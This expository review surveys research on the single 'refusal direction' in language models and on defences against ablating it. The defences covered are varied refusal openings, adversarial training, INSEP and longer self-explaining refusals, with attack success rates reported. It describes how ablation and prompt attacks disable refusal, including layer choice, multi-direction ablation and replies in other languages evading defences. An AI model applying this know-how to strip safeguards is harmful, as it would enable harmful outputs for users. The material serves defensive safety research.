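Labunets proves a lemma about the first words of the refusals in a training set. Represent each refusal by a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the refusal's first token and 0 for all the others. With N refusals, the total squared length is N. Two refusals that begin alike have the same vector, and two that begin differently have perpendicular ones. The best line therefore runs along the entry for the commonest first token, and it captures a squared length of 1 for each refusal that begins with that token. This gives

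stable rank = N / (number of refusals that begin with the commonest token)

| First tokens of 80 refusals | Refusals with the commonest one | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 | 1 |
| 60 the same | 60 | 1.33 |
| Sixteen equally common | 5 | 16 |

In the second case, the stable rank is 1.33 whether the other 20 refusals share one opening or have 20 different ones. A training set can therefore contain many ways of refusing and still be highly concentrated, as long as one is much more common than the rest.

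The lemma describes the training text, but the resulting pushes can be much more concentrated than the text. In the toy example, the vectors for "I" and "Sorry" are perpendicular, but the pushes (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both also point away from "Sure". With sixteen equally common openings of this kind, the stable rank is 16 for the first tokens but only 32/17, or about 1.88, for the pushes. The stable rank of the pushes stays below 2 however many such openings are added.

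Labunets observed a similar levelling-off. With a fixed set of 80 harmful prompts and refusals drawn from 1 to 16 openings, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose at first but soon flattened. It was higher in the middle of the model, where ablation works best, averaging 2.27 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer. The variety in openings therefore does reach the layers that matter for refusal, although in one setting the gradients at layer 7 had only about half the stable rank of the first tokens themselves.

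### Comparing the changes with the refusal direction

If refusal training created the refusal direction, the changes it causes in activations should resemble that direction. Labunets compared the two in the finished chat model, using seven sets of 60 prompts. Training steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction. Steps towards a harmful reply or random English words moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The changes had a stable rank of roughly 1 to 3, as did the differences between individual harmful activations and the harmless average.

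The two sets of vectors were less alike in their finer details. At layer 7, with the averages set aside, their overlap depended more on which prompts Labunets used than on whether the training step was towards a refusal.

Another limitation is that the comparison uses a finished model. This model already refuses through the direction, so a training step that makes "I" more probable after a harmful request would probably strengthen the direction whatever its origin. The comparison is consistent with the explanation, but measurements from the original refusal training would be better evidence.

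The published versions of OLMo-2 1B give a rough view of that training. Labunets tested each version on 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and ablation had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation removed some of those refusals. After preference tuning and after reinforcement learning, it still refused nearly all of them, but ablation removed many more refusals.

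The base model rarely refused, so ablation had few refusals to remove, and the result is weak evidence about whether the model had a refusal direction. Ablation was considerably more effective on the later versions than on the version after supervised fine-tuning, even though their directions were nearly parallel to that version's and the stable ranks were similar. Something other than stable rank must also affect how easily ablation disables refusal. The versions differ in their data, training objective and amount of training, so Labunets doesn't attribute the change to any one stage.

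### Refusals with one to sixteen openings

Labunets tested the effect of varied openings in two ways, the first without training. From a large collection of harmful prompts with example replies, Labunets assembled nine sets of 80 prompts that the model refused. The number of different openings among a set's example replies ranged from 1 to 16. In sets with more openings, the model's activations had a higher stable rank, and ablation removed slightly fewer refusals. But the prompts also differed between sets, so a wider range of topics could have produced the same result.

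The second test kept the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answered and fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse them. Each copy was trained on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, all equally common. The copies learned at different speeds, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals.

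For two of the copies, Labunets also tracked the effect of ablation throughout fine-tuning. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points (22 of 40 questions) with 8 openings and 37.5 points (15 of 40) with 16.

The difference of seven questions is in the predicted direction, but chance could account for much of it. The pattern across all five copies makes the result more credible. Even with 16 openings, though, ablation could remove 15 refusals. In both copies that Labunets tracked, ablation also had less effect as fine-tuning continued, which is puzzling because ordinary chat models remain vulnerable after far more training.

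The test is limited as evidence about real safety training because its questions were harmless and the model already had a refusal direction that the new refusals could reuse. Labunets estimated each ablated direction from the same 40 questions used to test it, so the results don't show whether ablating it would also work on other requests. The evidence comes from English text and a single model with a billion parameters, and the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of the reply.

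Labunets also ablated only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, ablating several at once might still disable it. Labunets concludes that varied openings alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

The experiment didn't use different refusal openings for different kinds of harm. If similar wording is why different harms share a direction, the directions for fraud and weapons requests should overlap less when their refusals always begin differently. Testing this would check the explanation more directly.

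### Refusal before refusal training

A second account traces the direction to what a model learns from ordinary text, before chat training. Arditi and colleagues had found that the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests in base models. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) asked whether base models also use it to refuse. They presented requests to three base models as a conversation with an assistant and searched the replies for refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

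In two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the direction taken from the chat version removed nearly all refusals, and adding it increased them. The team concludes that chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that these models already had.

The base models may have learned that mechanism from other chatbots. Developers trained both after ChatGPT's release, when its refusals had spread across the web, and they may have filtered the text or added synthetic examples. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a better test because its training text was older. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but ablation made little difference. In its chat version, Vicuna 7B, ablating the chat model's own direction reduced refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. For this pair, chat training seems to have changed how the model refuses as well as how often.

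Kissane and colleagues later tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public text collection that predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests. When they added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Refusal rates in base models evidently depend heavily on the prompt, so the low rate in OLMo-2 1B doesn't contradict the 48% average.

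*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that refusal directions transfer poorly the other way, from base models to fine-tuned ones. A direction estimated in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was much less effective in the fine-tuned versions than their own directions. The study reached the same conclusion for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models whose chat direction had worked on the base version. Chat training must therefore do more than strengthen a fixed signal.

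Noisy estimates could make directions from two versions of a model look more different than they are. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) checked for this by re-estimating its directions. The cosine similarity between estimates was above 0.9 for most versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. For fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, it was 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers, so noise is a more serious concern for that model.

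If a base model already has a weak refusal mechanism, it is less surprising that models from several developers end up with similar ones, or that a few thousand demonstrations were enough for Llama 2. This doesn't explain why further training keeps refusals of so many harms concentrated along one direction. Labunets attributes that concentration to the repeated openings, but they don't explain why LLaMA 1 or Pythia refused before any refusal training.

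The accounts could also both be true. In the formula for the change in activation, the push comes from the example refusals, while J × Jᵀ depends on what the model has already learned. If a base model already strongly links harmful requests to declining, even varied pushes could mostly strengthen that link. Varying the openings would then help less than the lemma implies. Neither study tested this combination.

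### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Developers could also train a model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, soon after the thirteen-model experiment. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs or activations that an attacker has altered. Their method removes the refusal direction for some of the harmful requests in training and still trains the model to refuse them. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, the method keeps re-estimating it. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests with the direction left in place.

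The team expected this to help against prompt attacks too. In three models, they found that successful prompts from four kinds of attack all shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Restoring the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests largely stopped the attacks from working. These results support the idea that prompt attacks and ablation exploit the same weakness, and they are much broader evidence than Arditi and colleagues had from one suffix and one small model.

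The table compares each original model with one that received ordinary refusal training on the same data and one that received adversarial training. Each cell shows the attack success rate under ablation, followed by the over-refusal rate. Ablation here sets the component along the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests instead of zero.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Adversarial training |
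|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% / 2.8% | 50.8% / 3.6% | 10.4% / 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% / 7.6% | 70.0% / 11.6% | 21.1% / 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% / 10.8% | 44.2% / 11.6% | 18.8% / 11.3% |

After adversarial training, ablating the direction succeeded much less often in all three models. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone halved the success rate, so practice at refusing without the direction accounts for only part of the improvement. Over-refusal rose by four points in Mistral, but it rose by the same amount with ordinary training, so the adversarial part added no measurable over-refusal. MMLU scores changed by less than one point.

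The over-refusal figures may be too favourable because the models were trained on the same type of harmless request that the test contains. The figures come from 100 XSTest prompts, and the training data included 150 other prompts from that benchmark, with target answers.

Some prompt attacks still succeeded against the retrained Llama model, often by getting it to reply in Italian or very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the direction from a wider range of language. Their main test of removing the direction used essentially the same intervention as the training, so it couldn't show how well the models would withstand other ways of finding or removing the direction.

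A later benchmark found much less protection. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied seven defences, including this one, to eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They combined the results of five attacks into one score:

score = (1 − average harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU score kept

Directness is the share of replies that answer the question asked, so a model can't score high by refusing everything or producing nonsense. Average directness was 0.391 with refusal feature adversarial training and 0.469 without it, and five of the eight models scored lower with the training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the training lowered the average harm score under ordinary ablation only from 0.801 to 0.734. Over-refusal fell from 5.1% to 3.9%, so excessive caution doesn't explain the poor result.

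Brugere and colleagues also tested their own defence, which ranked first, and ran the others with their published default settings. Most of the defences they tuned on Qwen2.5-7B improved, by up to 0.32 points, so the low score may partly reflect settings that suited the original three models better. The benchmark also let the attacker choose the most effective layer for each defended model. Even so, the large gains Yu and colleagues reported don't carry over to every model.

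The new defence, INSEP, instead trains a model to keep its usual behaviour while making harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference-in-means direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered harm under ordinary ablation to 0.052, with 6.4% over-refusal. This doesn't show that refusal is spread over more directions, because an attacker who relies on the averages may ablate the wrong direction and leave a single shared mechanism intact. The team did not test an attacker who searches for directions by optimisation, as Wollschläger and colleagues did when they found several independent ones.

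Trained defences are also weaker against attackers who adapt to them. In Muhamed, Diab and Smith's tests on Llama-3 8B (*Decoy Direction Optimization*, 2026), the best defence had a worst-case attack success rate of 58%.

### Longer refusals that explain themselves

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to find and remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they therefore had GPT-4o write longer replies to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses explicitly and gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on these replies and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers, then tested the models on the 550 harmful questions in CatQA.

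| Model | Refusals before and after ablation, original | Refusals before and after ablation, retrained | MMLU before ablation, original and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 47.5%, 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.6%, 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 60.9%, 59.6% |

The retrained models kept more than 90% of their refusals, lost about one point on MMLU, and became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Ablation damaged them more than it damaged the original models. In the retrained Llama-2, it lowered the MMLU score by a further 4.6 points and left about 11% of replies incoherent. Ablating this model would therefore make it worse at other tasks while it still refused most harmful requests.

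The study didn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap. Both Qwen models refused more harmful requests after retraining, and the same training could have made them refuse more harmless ones too. Even when a refusal is justified, the user has to read an overview before learning that the model won't help. Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge that the longer replies could be a nuisance.

It is also unclear how much the longer refusals contributed, because the team didn't train a comparison model on short refusals of the same prompts. Ordinary refusal training alone had made Gemma 7B much harder to ablate in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The scoring may also favour the new format, since the judge model classified replies as safe or unsafe and could count a harmless overview as a refusal even if the model never went on to decline. A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, gave similar results,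 with refusal rates of 89.3% to 94.6% after ablation, but it also rates safety rather than refusal.

If the format is responsible for the improvement, the first words of a refusal may matter more than its length. A refusal that opens with an overview starts with the topic of the request, so refusals about phishing and shoplifting begin differently. The improvement is therefore consistent with both Labunets's explanation and the team's view that richer refusals spread the signal. Training one model on short refusals with varied openings and another on long refusals with the same opening would separate the two effects.

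Retraining may also have moved the refusal signal to a later point instead of spreading it. A model that begins its reply with an overview doesn't have to compute whether to refuse before its first word, and may do so only as it writes. The team estimated the direction at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed a signal that appears later. Searching the activations during the reply might then reveal one direction that still controls refusal.

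The team's evidence that retraining spreads the refusal direction comes from the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablation reduced this distance by 37.8% before retraining and by 13.4% after, so less of the difference lay along the removed direction in the retrained model. But the distance that remains after ablation doesn't predict refusal well across models. In Llama-2, it was 83.3 for the original model and 61.0 for the retrained one, yet the retrained model refused 92.7% of requests and the original 20.7%.

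The team tested the retrained models only against the original intervention, which ablates a single direction, and the later benchmark didn't include this defence. For each model, they tried many candidate directions and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. This test is stricter than using one fixed direction, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone removed several directions at once.

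The study does not report results for each CatQA category. After ablation, the retrained Qwen2.5-3B no longer refused 9% of the questions, or about 50. That is the size of one category, so the model could have stopped refusing almost all questions about one kind of harm.
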